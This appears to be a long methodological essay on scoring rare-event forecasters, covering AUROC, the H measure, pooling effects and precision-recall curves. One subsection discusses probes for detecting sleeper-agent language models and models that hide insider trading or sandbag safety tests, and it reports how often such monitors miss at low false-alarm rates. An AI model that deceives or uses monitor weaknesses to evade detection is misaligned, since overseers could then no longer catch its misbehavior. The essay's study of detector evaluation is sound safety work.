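A real attack had the same problem. The simplest method guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's error on it is small. Carlini and colleagues tried it on an image classifier trained on 25,000 small photos, with another 25,000 photos as non-members. The attack had an accuracy of 60%, but among the 1% of photos it rated most likely to be members, only 48% were, which is worse than chance. All of the 1% it rated least likely were non-members. The attack was good at recognizing photos that were *not*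 in the training data, which is of little use to someone trying to identify members, but accuracy and AUROC count this as much as recognizing members.

Carlini and colleagues then compared eight earlier attacks and one of their own, which checks the model's confidence in a record against the confidence of other models trained with and without that record. For the same kind of image classifier, three of the attacks scored as follows.

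| Attack | Accuracy | Recall at a false positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Small error on the record | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Long et al., which makes confident guesses only about unusual records | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The attack by Long et al. is much less accurate than the simplest attack but has far higher recall at low false positive rates. Carlini and colleagues therefore asked other researchers to report recall at very low false positive rates, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and to plot the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes. They preferred the false positive rate to precision because an attacker often doesn't know what share of records are members.

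This advice fits privacy particularly well because an attacker who identifies a few people with certainty has succeeded and loses nothing by making no guess about the rest. Missed coups do harm the users of a coup forecast, so a false positive rate of 0.001% would be far too strict for them. The right region of the ROC curve depends on how much missed coups and false alarms harm them.

### Detectors of misaligned AI models

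Rozenshteyn, who works on data privacy, argues in the forum post *PSA* that researchers who build detectors for misaligned AI models should adopt the same habits. In Rozenshteyn's experience, published privacy attacks became easier to compare after the field followed Carlini and colleagues' advice.

The post responds to Anthropic's research on "sleeper agents", language models that researchers trained to misbehave when a certain trigger appears, for example by writing insecure code. Anthropic built probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Some of the probes had AUROCs above 99%. Rozenshteyn objected that nearly all the probes scored between 97% and 99%, so AUROC could hardly tell them apart. Anthropic's plots zoomed in on false positive rates from 0 to 5%, but readers could estimate recall from them only at rates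 of about 1% or higher. Rozenshteyn asked for recall at false positive rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05 and for a ROC plot with logarithmic axes.

One of the researchers behind the Anthropic post agreed and supplied both. The reply, collected in *All of Monte M's Comments + Replies*, gives these figures for the main plot:

| False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.256 |
| 0.01 | 0.895 |
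| 0.05 | 0.968 |

The recall of 0.256 is the important number for anyone who wants to monitor a widely used model. At that threshold, the probe would raise 1,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts and still miss about three quarters of the prompts that trigger bad behavior, which a reader would not expect from an AUROC of 99%.

Reporting has since improved in places. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) tested probes on a language model that concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. It gives AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999, but also reports that the probe catches 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at a threshold that 1% of ordinary chat responses exceed. Measuring the false positive rate on ordinary chat is sensible because that is mostly what a monitor would see in real use.

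Elsewhere AUROC is still the usual main score. In their 2024 survey, Flores and colleagues found that it was the most common metric at the health conference and the second most common at the other two. CLSGen, from 2026, also uses it as the main score.

### Hand's argument that AUROC is incoherent

Hand's objection goes further than crossing curves. It concerns what AUROC assumes about the costs of errors, and it applies to calibrated forecasts, or to users who adjust their thresholds to make up for miscalibration. Suppose that a false alarm costs $c$ and a miss costs $1-c$. By the cost rule, the user should then act when the probability exceeds $c$, and $c$ equals $1/(1+L)$ in the earlier notation. With a base rate of $b$, the average loss per case is

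$$\text{loss}(c) = c\,(1-b)\cdot\text{false positive rate} + (1-c)\,b\cdot(1-\text{recall})$$

where the false positive rate and recall are those at threshold $c$. The argument has five premises:

1. Users choose the threshold that minimizes their loss.
2. The evaluator doesn't know $c$, so a fair overall score is the loss averaged over a range of plausible values of $c$, with more weight on the likelier ones.
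3. AUROC amounts to such an average, in which the weights are the forecaster's own distribution of forecasts.
4. Different forecasters have different distributions of forecasts.
5. The relative cost of a miss depends on the problem and not on who made the forecast.

Hand concludes that AUROC applies a different standard to each forecaster, like measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimeters and then comparing the numbers.

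Premise 3 is the surprising one. In symbols, if the evaluator draws $c$ at random from the forecaster's own forecasts, then

$$\text{average loss} = 2b(1-b)(1-\text{AUROC})$$

The formula holds because, for calibrated forecasts, $c$ times the number of cases forecast at $c$ is the number of events among them. With these weights, the cost of false alarms becomes the number of pairs in which a non-event has a higher forecast than an event. The cost of misses becomes the same number, from the same pairs, so each pair counts twice.

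For A and C the formula gives 0.00196 per case, or 19.6 over 10,000 cases. The table shows where that number comes from.

| Forecaster | Threshold $c$ | False alarms as bad as one miss | Weight | Loss over 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 4 | 2% | 80 |
| A | 0.05 | 19 | 8% | 65 |
| A | 0.01 | 99 | 10% | 29 |
| A | 0.00125 | 799 | 80% | 12.4 |
| C | 0.50 | 1 | 1% | 50 |
| C | 0.022 | 45 | 18.4% | 50 |
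| C | 0.0012 | 805 | 80.6% | 12.3 |

Using AUROC amounts to assuming that 8% of A's users think a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and that none of C's users do. The choice of weights changes which forecaster scores better. If the evaluator scores both with A's weights, C has the lower average loss, 17.7 against 19.6, but with C's weights A's loss is lower by the same margin. Each forecaster does worse than the other under its own weights because those weights fall on the thresholds where a whole group of its cases is borderline.

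Hand's solution is the H measure, which averages the loss with the same weights for every forecaster and rescales it so that 1 is perfect. Hand prefers that evaluators choose weights that suit their problem, but also proposed a default that peaks at $c = 0.5$. That default is a poor fit for rare events because it puts about 90% of the weight on thresholds above 0.20, where A never raises an alarm.

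Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, recommend moving the peak of the weights to the base rate, since people usually consider it worse to miss a rare event than to raise a false alarm. But at a base rate of 1%, about 64% of the weight would still fall above 0.20, so evaluators of rare events would do better to choose their own weights.

### Replies to Hand

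Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reject the premise that users choose the best threshold. They argue that users may not know how to find it, and that the best threshold on past data may not be the best on new data. Flach and colleagues also point out that AUROC, read as the share of event/non-event pairs ranked correctly, doesn't depend on costs, so Hand's criticism applies only to AUROC as a measure of decisions.

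In their alternative, the user picks a case at random and uses its forecast as the threshold, whatever the costs are, and every value of $c$ is equally likely. If the costs are doubled, so that each error costs 1 when $c$ is 0.5, the expected loss per case is

$$2b(1-b)(1-\text{AUROC}) + \frac{b^2+(1-b)^2}{2}$$

The weights no longer depend on the forecaster, so AUROC is coherent on this reading. But the imagined user chooses thresholds at random and so flags half of all cases on average, even when events are rare. At a base rate of 1%, this gives A an expected loss of 0.492 and a perfect forecaster 0.490, while never acting would give a loss of only 0.01.

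Flach and colleagues also give a version in which the penalty for a miss rises as events become rarer. A's loss is then about 0.30, against 0.50 for never acting, which is a more reasonable result. Still, users who sometimes fail to choose the best threshold are very different from users who choose one at random.

A better defense is that AUROC measures ranking for a user who can follow up a limited number of cases but doesn't yet know how many. The number of alarms then sets the threshold, so it makes sense for the threshold to differ between forecasters. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, accept that AUROC is coherent in this situation, and Flores and colleagues recommend it for the same one. If every number of alarms from none to all cases is equally likely, then

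$$\text{average recall} = \frac{b}{2} + (1-b)\cdot\text{AUROC}$$

which is 0.897 for both A and C.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos reply that this assumption is seldom realistic, because it makes flagging almost everyone as likely as flagging almost no one. Their 2021 paper gives the example of Stoneman syndrome, which affects about one person in 2 million. No doctor screening for it would want to flag 90% of the population. The reply is strong for rare events in general, because the plausible numbers of alarms are nearly always a small share of the cases.

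*On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024), which defends AUROC against a different critique, argues that many of the complaints about it would apply to any metric. That is partly true, since any single number weights some uses more than others. But evaluators who have even a rough idea of the user's capacity can choose better weights than AUROC's. For example, if every number of alarms up to 500 is equally likely, C catches 48 events on average and A catches 37.

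## How easy non-events and mixed base rates raise AUROC

An evaluator can raise AUROC without improving the forecasts, simply by adding cases that nobody worries about. Suppose that A's data also included 90,000 obviously safe cases, that A gave each of them a forecast of 0, and that none was an event. Every new non-event ranks below all 100 events and so scores 100 points:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{892{,}000 + 90{,}000 \times 100}{100 \times 99{,}900} = \frac{9{,}892{,}000}{9{,}990{,}000} \approx 0.990$$

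A is no better at forecasting the original 10,000 cases. The top 200 cases still include 40 events, so precision among them remains 0.20. Average precision, which summarizes precision over all levels of recall, is also unchanged, because A gives every event a higher probability than any of the new cases.

The increase takes hardly any skill. A forecaster who gave 0.01 to all of the original cases and 0 to the new ones would have an AUROC of 0.950, higher than A's score on the original data. In general, if a share $s$ of the non-events rank below every event, then

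$$\text{AUROC} = s + (1-s)\cdot\text{AUROC on the remaining cases}$$

This also shrinks the differences between forecasters. A's lead over the forecaster who knows nothing about the original cases falls from 0.40 to 0.04.

The rule that AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate applies when the mix of non-events stays the same. Here the mix changed, because 90% of non-events now have a forecast of 0. If the 90,000 new non-events had been spread over A's four groups in the same proportions as the old ones, AUROC would have stayed the same and precision would have fallen.

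| Data | Base rate | AUROC | Precision in A's top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 10,000 cases | 1% | 0.901 | 0.20 |
| With 90,000 non-events forecast at 0 | 0.1% | 0.990 | 0.20 |
| With 90,000 non-events like the old ones | 0.1% | 0.901 | 0.024 |

*ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) gives an example from gold prospecting in the Murchison area of Western Australia. Ranking places by their distance from the nearest geological fault gives an AUROC of 0.89 for the whole map. But no known deposit is more than 17.9 km from a fault, while some of the land is 128.9 km from one. On land within 20 km of a fault, the AUROC is 0.79. By the formula above, roughly half of the map must be more than 20 km from a fault, where the ranking correctly places all the land below every known deposit. The 0.89 is the right figure for a prospector who might look anywhere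 on the map, and the 0.79 is right for one who already knows to stay near faults.

### Pooling groups with different base rates

AUROC can be high even if a forecaster can't tell apart any two cases in the same group. Suppose a high-risk group has 1,000 cases and 100 events, and a low-risk group has 9,000 cases and 9 events. A forecaster who gives each case its group's base rate, 0.10 or 0.001, gets an AUROC of about 0.91.

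| Event from | Non-event from | Pairs | Points per pair | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk group | High-risk group | 90,000 | 0.5 | 45,000 |
| High-risk group | Low-risk group | 899,100 | 1 | 899,100 |
| Low-risk group | High-risk group | 8,100 | 0 | 0 |
| Low-risk group | Low-risk group | 80,919 | 0.5 | 40,459.5 |
| Total | | 1,078,119 | | 984,559.5 |

The AUROC is 984,559.5/1,078,119, or 0.913, slightly higher than A's. Within each group, the AUROC is 0.5. About 83% of the pairs match an event from the high-risk group with a non-event from the low-risk group, and knowing the two base rates is enough to rank all of those pairs correctly.

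*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), on bias in medical data, breaks the overall AUROC into the same four parts. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), on predicting whether a language model's attempt at a problem will succeed, reduces them to two:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of pairs in which both cases come from the same group. In the example it is only 0.16, so the pooled score mostly measures whether the forecaster knows which group is riskier.

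Pooling data sets can raise or lower AUROC, depending on which set gets inflated scores. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) simulated a model's scores on two data sets, with an AUROC of 0.70 in each. When 20% of cases in the first set and 80% in the second were positive, and the model inflated all its scores in the second set, the combined AUROC was 0.85. When the set with inflated scores had fewer positives, combining the sets lowered the AUROC. Pooling would similarly lower the AUROC of a coup forecaster who ranked countries well within each region but overstated the risk throughout a safe region.

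### Outbreaks of conflict after long periods of peace

Armed conflict is a good test of how much this matters. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh (2021) forecast whether a country at peace would have any battle deaths in the following month. They excluded months of continuing conflict, which left 2,112 outbreaks in 56,005 country-months, a base rate of 3.8%.

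The risk of a conflict outbreak is close to 40% just after a conflict ends, and almost 90% of outbreaks come within two years of earlier violence. After ten quiet years, the monthly risk is about 0.2%. Mueller and Rauh call forecasting outbreaks after long quiet periods the "hard problem". These forecasts matter most for prevention, because a first outbreak can trap a country in repeated violence, and because policymakers hardly need a model to know that a country just out of a war is at risk.

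Mueller and Rauh's data covered more than 190 countries and over 4 million news articles. A topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, reduced each country's monthly news to the shares of 30 topics, such as terrorism, trade and the military. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, turned these shares into a probability. They tested the model on every month from February 2005 to August 2020. For each month they used only earlier data, then added the new month, re-estimated the topics and retrained the model.

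They compared three versions. One used only conflict history, measured as the time since the last battle death and since the last months with at least 50 and at least 500 deaths. Another used only the news, and the third used both. They computed AUROC for all cases, then scored the same forecasts on the hard cases, which were countries with no battle deaths for ten years.

| Model | AUROC, all cases | AUROC, hard cases |
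|---|---|---|
| Conflict history | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News topics | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

On all cases, the news seems to add nothing to three numbers about past violence. On the hard cases, those three numbers do hardly better than chance, and all of the skill comes from the news. The history model fails there partly by definition, because every hard case follows a long peace. But that failure is also why the pooled score of 0.92 is such a poor guide to the forecasts that a prevention agency needs.

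The pooled score was also a poor guide to which method to use. With both kinds of data, a logistic regression scored nearly as well as a random forest on all cases (AUROC 0.91 against 0.92) but much worse on the hard cases (0.64 against 0.79). Forecasts for a year ahead scored higher than forecasts for the next month on all cases (0.96 against 0.92) but lower on the hard cases (0.71 against 0.79). These hard-case scores are uncertain. The 95% interval for the 0.79 runs from 0.71 to 0.86, about as wide as Hanley and McNeil's formula gives for 50 events.

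An AUROC of 0.79 doesn't show whether the hard-case forecasts are good enough to act on. Mueller and Rauh assume that an outbreak costs $100 billion, that an intervention costs $1 billion and that one intervention in four works. Intervening is worthwhile when the risk is above 1/25, or 4%, and the threshold that minimized costs in their test was 4.7%. About 16% of the interventions at that threshold would have come before an outbreak, but most would have been in countries with recent violence. A country with ten years of peace would reach the threshold only if its risk were about 20 times the usual risk for such countries.

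Mueller, Rauh and Seimon (2024), in *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics*, evaluated a later version of the system. It forecast armed conflict in the next 12 months, counting a conflict only if it killed at least 0.5 people per million inhabitants in a month. For all outbreaks, precision stayed above 80% at a recall of just over 50%. For the hard cases, which are outbreaks after more than five years of peace, precision was around 20% at a recall of only 20%. That precision is still well above the base rate of a few percent.

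Easy events raise precision, much as easy non-events raise AUROC. A precision of 80% for all outbreaks mostly reflects countries where violence had recently stopped. Someone who wants warnings about peaceful countries should expect four false alarms for every hit.

### Higher AUROC for rarer illnesses

Chance differences in how hard the cases are can also make a model seem better at predicting rare events. *EveryQuery* (Chandak, Kondas and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, trained on health records, that takes a patient's history and a structured question, such as whether the patient will die within 30 days, and returns a probability. In tests on 165 questions in three data sets, AUROC tended to be higher for rarer outcomes, with rank correlations between AUROC and base rate of −0.40, −0.59 and −0.38. Chandak and colleagues conclude that the model discriminates better on rarer outcomes.

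That is true as a description of the 165 scores, but the rare outcomes differ from the common ones in other ways. For example, some questions concern the same outcome over different periods. These are the results for the deaths of intensive care patients, with a comparison model that simulates each patient's future 20 times and counts how often the event happens:

| Death within | Base rate | *EveryQuery* AUROC | Simulation model AUROC |
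|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 29.3% | 0.831 | 0.727 |
| 90 days | 20.7% | 0.849 | 0.747 |
| 28 days | 14.6% | 0.874 | 0.771 |
| 3 days | 4.0% | 0.939 | 0.833 |
| 1 day | 1.6% | 0.959 | 0.894 |

Death within a day is rarer than death within a year, but it is easier to predict because a patient who is about to die is usually visibly very ill. Both models do better as the period gets shorter, at least partly because the questions get easier.

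AUROC also depends on the mix of patients. For death within five years, it was 0.887 among outpatients in general (base rate 2.8%), 0.813 among those with type 2 diabetes (12.1%) and 0.773 among those with heart failure (16.8%). The general group probably includes many healthy people whom any model would rank low, like the 90,000 safe cases added to A's data.

Some diagnosis codes may be easy to predict for non-medical reasons. Among the heart failure patients, one of the highest AUROCs, 0.965, was for predicting whether a code for stage 3b kidney disease would appear within three years. US hospitals could not use that code before October 2020, so every patient whose three years ended earlier is a non-event. A model that can distinguish old records from recent ones could rank those patients low without using any information about their kidneys. The test also includes the older code that this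 one replaced, which suggests that the records span the change.

The correlations are also less certain than they look. Ten of the 100 questions in the largest data set ask whether a heart failure patient will be admitted to the hospital within a year, and nine of those add a condition about not starting some drug. All ten have a base rate of 22.2% and an AUROC of about 0.74, so nearly the same result counts ten times.

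The comparison with the simulation model is more informative, because both models rank the same patients on the same question. *EveryQuery*'s lead was larger for rarer outcomes in two of the three data sets. Much of this pattern probably comes from a weakness of the simulation method, which Chandak and colleagues acknowledge. With 20 simulated futures, a patient with a 1% risk has an 82% chance of getting a forecast of exactly 0, so most patients tie at 0.

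The study shows that a model can rank patients well on outcomes that affect 1% of them, and that asking for a probability directly works better than estimating it from a few simulations. It can't show that rarity itself helps, or that the forecasts are good enough to act on, since Chandak and colleagues report neither precision nor a Brier score.

### Scoring within groups

The direct remedy is to compare events only with non-events from the same group. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) does this for a model that analyzes tissue images. The paper calculates AUROC within each cluster of similar diagnoses and averages the results, weighted by cluster size.

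When events are rare, weighting groups by size can give most of the weight to an imprecise AUROC. In the two-group example, the low-risk group would get 90% of the weight, although it has only nine events and its AUROC has a standard error of about 0.10. Weighting by the number of event/non-event pairs would give it 47%. A group with no events has no AUROC, so most countries can't be scored individually, and the evaluator has to use broader groups, such as countries with similar histories.

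*Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) is a good example of comparing two forecasters this way. It tested whether language models forecast cancer deaths better after seeing examples of similar patients rather than random ones. A model can raise its pooled AUROC by giving higher probabilities of death for deadlier cancers, so the study measured the difference in AUROC within each of 11 cancers, on the same patients, and combined the differences. It also reports in how many cancers the difference was positive, and treats two methods as equivalent only if the whole 95% interval for the difference lies within 0.03 of zero.

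Time periods can serve as groups too. If some years are much more violent than others, a forecaster can raise its pooled AUROC by giving higher probabilities in those years, which doesn't help an agency decide which countries to watch this year. Mueller and colleagues calculated AUROC separately for each year, and for two-year periods when forecasting outbreaks after long peace. They found no dramatic swings, even though the test period included the Arab Spring.

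Another remedy is to compare the real model with a simple one, as Mueller and Rauh did with conflict history. A pooled AUROC of 0.92 is much less impressive if a three-variable model also scores 0.92. The simple model must not use the outcomes it is forecasting, though, and *It's the Problem, Not the Path* describes one way this can go wrong. Suppose a country had coup attempts in 4 of 10 years, and an evaluator forecasts each year using the rate in the other nine. A year with a coup attempt gets 3/9 and a year without one gets 4/9, so within that country every quiet year ranks above every coup year and the AUROC is 0. Using only earlier years avoids this.

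### Pooled questions for language models

Tests of language models as forecasters often pool questions about unrelated subjects. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), for example, reports one AUROC for each model over 965 questions. Paleka and colleagues note that such sets usually mix events with nearly even odds and rare events. In their example, half of the questions have a base rate of 50% and half a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who knew only which half each question belonged to would have an AUROC of about 0.78.

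*Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) sorts its questions into easy, medium and hard by averaging the forecasts of all the systems it tests. A question is hard if that average is very uncertain. Ignoring the outcome is sensible, because picking the events that most systems missed would favor whichever system happened to disagree with the rest. But this definition doesn't suit rare events. If every system gives a coup a 1% chance, the average is nearly certain, so the question counts as easy even if the coup happens. Ten years without violence is a better definition of a hard case, because it identifies the countries where a warning would be most useful.

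ForecastBench, a public ranking of forecasting systems, adjusts for difficulty in another way. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* explains that the ranking subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's error on it. This makes the comparison fairer when systems answered different questions. If they all answered the same ones, the adjustment changes every average by the same amount, so it can't show which systems are good only at the easy questions.

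Simple baselines can outperform language models at forecasting. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) asked 24 models about events in simulated worlds, such as whether any city would be destroyed, and measured the mean squared distance between their forecasts and the true probabilities. On 750 questions chosen to have middling probabilities, the models averaged 0.141. Forecasting the base rate for each type of question scored 0.074, and always answering 0.5 scored 0.075. This choice of questions favors 0.5, but 0.5 still beat every model when the questions were weighted to account for that.

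## Precision-recall curves and the dispute over average precision

Adding obviously safe cases to A's data raised its AUROC but not its precision, because precision ignores correct rejections. For this reason, many researchers who study rare events plot precision against recall instead of using a ROC curve. They summarize the plot with average precision, also called the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC).

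### Drawing the curve

The evaluator lowers the threshold step by step, as for a ROC curve, and at each step plots recall on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical axis.

| Forecaster | Threshold | Alarms | Hits | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 200 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.200 |
| A | 0.05 | 1,000 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.080 |
| A | 0.01 | 2,000 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| A | 0.00125 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.010 |
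| C | 0.50 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| C | 0.022 | 1,940 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.046 |
| C | 0.0012 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.010 |

Average precision multiplies the precision at each threshold by the recall gained since the previous one, and adds up the results:

$$\text{AP}_A = 0.40 \times 0.20 + 0.40 \times 0.08 + 0.10 \times 0.045 + 0.10 \times 0.01 \approx 0.118$$

$$\text{AP}_C = 0.50 \times 0.50 + 0.40 \times 0.046 + 0.10 \times 0.01 \approx 0.270$$

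Using each event's forecast in turn as the threshold and averaging the resulting precisions gives the same number. For A, the precision is 0.20 for 40 events, 0.08 for 40, 0.045 for 10 and 0.01 for 10.

C's average precision is more than twice A's, although their AUROCs are equal. About 93% of C's score comes from its first 100 alarms, half of which are hits. B gets 0.118, the same as A, because average precision depends only on the ranking. Like AUROC, it doesn't measure whether the probabilities are correct.

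### The chance level is the base rate

When cases are ranked at random, precision equals the base rate at every threshold, so average precision is about 0.01 in the example. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, point out that this chance level depends on the base rate. It is 0.5 when half of the cases are events and 0.09 when there are ten non-events for every event, while the chance level of AUROC is always 0.5.

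An average precision of 0.118 is therefore good at a base rate of 1% and terrible at a base rate of 50%. The score also depends on which cases the evaluator keeps. If an evaluator keeps all 100 events but only a random tenth of the non-events, A's AUROC doesn't change, but its top group now has 40 events and 16 non-events, and its average precision rises from 0.118 to 0.513. Anyone who samples the non-events this way has to correct for it before reporting precision.

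Some researchers divide average precision by the base rate to make it comparable between groups. Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer*, did this for a model that uses blood tests to predict which complications cancer patients will develop within two years. The raw scores were hard to compare because the base rates differed so much. For one type of secondary cancer, average precision was 0.40 among ovarian cancer patients, where the base rate was 28%, and 0.02 among myeloma patients, where it was 1%.

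The ratio was highest for the rarest complications. Among the grouped outcomes, it was 6.1 for myelodysplastic syndromes, a group of bone marrow disorders, and 1.5 for bacterial infections. But the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the base rate, which is 3.8 for bacterial infections (base rate 26%) and 100 for an outcome with a base rate of 1%. This limit explains some of the pattern. The 6.1 is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 15.1. The same effect lowers A's ratio from about 12 in the full data to 5.6 after the evaluator discards nine tenths of the non-events. Dividing by the base rate shows how far a forecaster is above chance, but it doesn't make scores comparable across base rates.

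### How software changes the number

Average precision treats the curve as a series of steps. Other methods connect the points differently, and the choice of method matters when many cases share a forecast, as they do for A and C.

Straight lines are correct between the points of a ROC curve but not between the points of a precision-recall curve. For example, alarms on A's top 200 cases and a random half of the next 800 have a precision of 0.10 (60 hits in 600 alarms). A straight line between 0.20 and 0.08 would put precision at 0.14. Saito and Rehmsmeier give the correct formula. Between a threshold with $TP_1$ hits and $FP_1$ false alarms and a lower one with $TP_2$ and $FP_2$, the precision after $x$ more hits is

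$$\frac{TP_1 + x}{TP_1 + x + FP_1 + \dfrac{FP_2-FP_1}{TP_2-TP_1}\,x}$$

With $x = 20$, this is 60/(60 + 160 + 19 × 20), or 0.10.

The area under the curve also depends on where the curve starts. Some programs always start it at a recall of 0 and a precision of 1, even if the first group of alarms has low precision. The table shows the area for A, C, and a forecaster who gives every case the base rate.

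| How the program connects the points | A | C | Base rate for every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps (average precision) | 0.118 | 0.270 | 0.010 |
| Correct formula between points | 0.132 | 0.291 | 0.010 |
| Straight lines | 0.145 | 0.362 | 0.010 |
| Straight lines, starting at a precision of 1 | 0.305 | 0.487 | 0.505 |

In the last row, the forecaster who can't tell any two cases apart has the highest score.

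Common programs do make these errors. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, tested ten tools used in more than 3,000 published studies. For one classifier that identified a type of immune cell, the tools gave six different values, from 0.416 to 0.684. In a competition to predict a complication of pregnancy, one of the 13 teams ranked first with some tools and last with others. Most of the tools agreed on AUROC. Chen and colleagues advise against joining points on the curve with straight lines and ask researchers to name the tool, its version and its method.

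### The argument from rarity

Davis and Goadrich worked out the link between the two curves in 2006. With a base rate of $b$, each point on a ROC curve gives one point on the precision-recall curve:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b \cdot \text{recall}}{b \cdot \text{recall} + (1-b)\cdot \text{false positive rate}}$$

At a given recall, a lower false positive rate means higher precision. If one forecaster's ROC curve is never below another's, the same is true of its precision-recall curve. The two plots contain the same information given the base rate, but rankings based on the areas under them can differ when the forecasters' curves cross.

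Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that the precision-recall plot is easier to read correctly when events are rare. They compare two sets of 20 cases, one with 10 events and one with 5. In both, recall is 0.6 and the false positive rate is 0.4, so the point on the ROC plot is the same. But precision is 0.6 in the first set and 0.33 in the second, and someone who has to act on the alarms will notice the difference. Readers of ROC plots tend to assume that a low false positive rate means most alarms are correct, which is wrong for A at a threshold of 0.05.

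This is a strong argument for showing the precision-recall curve, but a weaker one for using the area under it to choose between forecasters, because a reader who sees only 0.118 doesn't learn A's precision at any threshold.

Cranmer and Desmarais (2016), in *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?*, recommend the area under the precision-recall curve. They forecast which countries would start conflicts with which others, and note that fewer than 1,000 of the more than one million possible wars between two countries since 1816 took place. They argue that the ROC curve gives non-events the same weight as events, so a model that never predicts war would do well.

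That is true of accuracy but not of AUROC, which is 0.5 for a model that gives every pair of countries the same forecast. The non-events don't outweigh the events in AUROC, either. In A's data, each event appears in 9,900 pairings of an event with a non-event, and each non-event appears in only 100, so one event counts as much as 99 non-events.

Cranmer and Desmarais have a better argument, based on their plots. In their best model, the false positive rate was tiny at all but the lowest thresholds, and most of the area under the ROC curve lay beneath a part of the curve determined by fewer than ten cases. The cases were spread more evenly along the precision-recall curve. A's AUROC has the same problem, since most of it comes from very low thresholds. This supports looking at the top of the ranking, and average precision is one way to do that.

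### How the two scores weight errors

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the claim that rare events make average precision better than AUROC. They searched more than 1.5 million papers with keywords and language models, checked the results by hand, and found 424 papers that make the claim. Of these, 167 cite nothing for it, and 135 cite only papers that don't make it. The papers cite Davis and Goadrich most often, 144 times. According to McDermott and colleagues, Davis and Goadrich say that the precision-recall curve can be more informative when events are rare, but never say that evaluators should prefer the area under it.

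Their mathematical argument starts by writing both scores in the same form. Pick an event at random and use its forecast as the threshold. If no two cases have the same forecast, then

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \text{average of } (\text{false positive rate})$$

$$\text{AP} = 1 - (1-b) \cdot \text{average of } \left(\frac{\text{false positive rate}}{\text{share of cases with alarms}}\right)$$

The second formula holds because $(1-b)$ times the false positive rate is the share of all cases that are false alarms. Dividing it by the share of cases with alarms gives the share of alarms that are false, which is 1 minus precision. This division is the only difference between the formulas that depends on the forecaster. One false alarm among 10 alarms lowers precision a lot and one among 2,000 barely lowers it, but both count the same in AUROC.

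A ranking of ten cases shows what follows. The events are in 2nd, 5th and 9th place, and the other seven cases are non-events.

| Place of event | Non-events above it | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 1 | 1/7 | 1/2 |
| 5th | 3 | 3/7 | 2/5 |
| 9th | 6 | 6/7 | 3/9 |

The AUROC is 0.524 (1 minus the average false positive rate), and average precision is 0.411. Each event has a non-event ranked directly above it. McDermott and colleagues call such a pair a mistake, and swapping the two cases corrects it.

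| Correction | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.524 | 0.411 |
| Event moves from 2nd to 1st | 0.571 | 0.578 |
| Event moves from 5th to 4th | 0.571 | 0.444 |
| Event moves from 9th to 8th | 0.571 | 0.425 |

AUROC rises by the same amount whichever mistake the forecaster corrects, because each correction fixes exactly one misordered pair. Average precision rises 12 times as much for the top mistake as for the bottom one. McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that AUROC gains equally from all such corrections, while average precision always gains more from a correction at a higher forecast.

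The part about AUROC is right, but the part about average precision has exceptions. If the events are in 10th, 11th, 12th and 14th place, moving the first up to 9th raises its precision from 1/10 to 1/9, a gain of 0.011, while moving the last up to 13th raises its precision from 4/14 to 4/13, a gain of 0.022. The proof leaves out the fact that a correction also reduces the number of alarms at that event's threshold. The gain for an event in place $r$ is its precision divided by $r - 1$, so gains shrink down the list whenever precision falls, as it normally does for a good forecaster. If A broke its ties at random, correcting a mistake near the 100th alarm would add about 25 times as much to its average precision as correcting one near the 1,000th.

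Average precision puts more weight on the cases with the highest forecast probabilities, whether events are rare or make up half of all cases.

### Groups with different base rates

McDermott and colleagues also argue that average precision can be unfair. Their third theorem concerns a high-risk group and a low-risk group with a much lower base rate, and assumes that the low-risk group's forecasts are calibrated. As that group's base rate approaches zero, the probability that the correction that most improves average precision lies entirely within the high-risk group approaches 1.

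This happens because calibrated forecasts for a low-risk group are nearly all low. If the group's base rate is 1%, at most 5% of its cases can have a forecast of 0.20 or more, since a larger share would imply more events than the group has. The group therefore hardly appears at the top of the list, where improvements raise average precision most. However, the theorem describes a limit in which a data set of fixed size eventually contains no events from the low-risk group, so it doesn't show how strong the effect is at realistic base rates.

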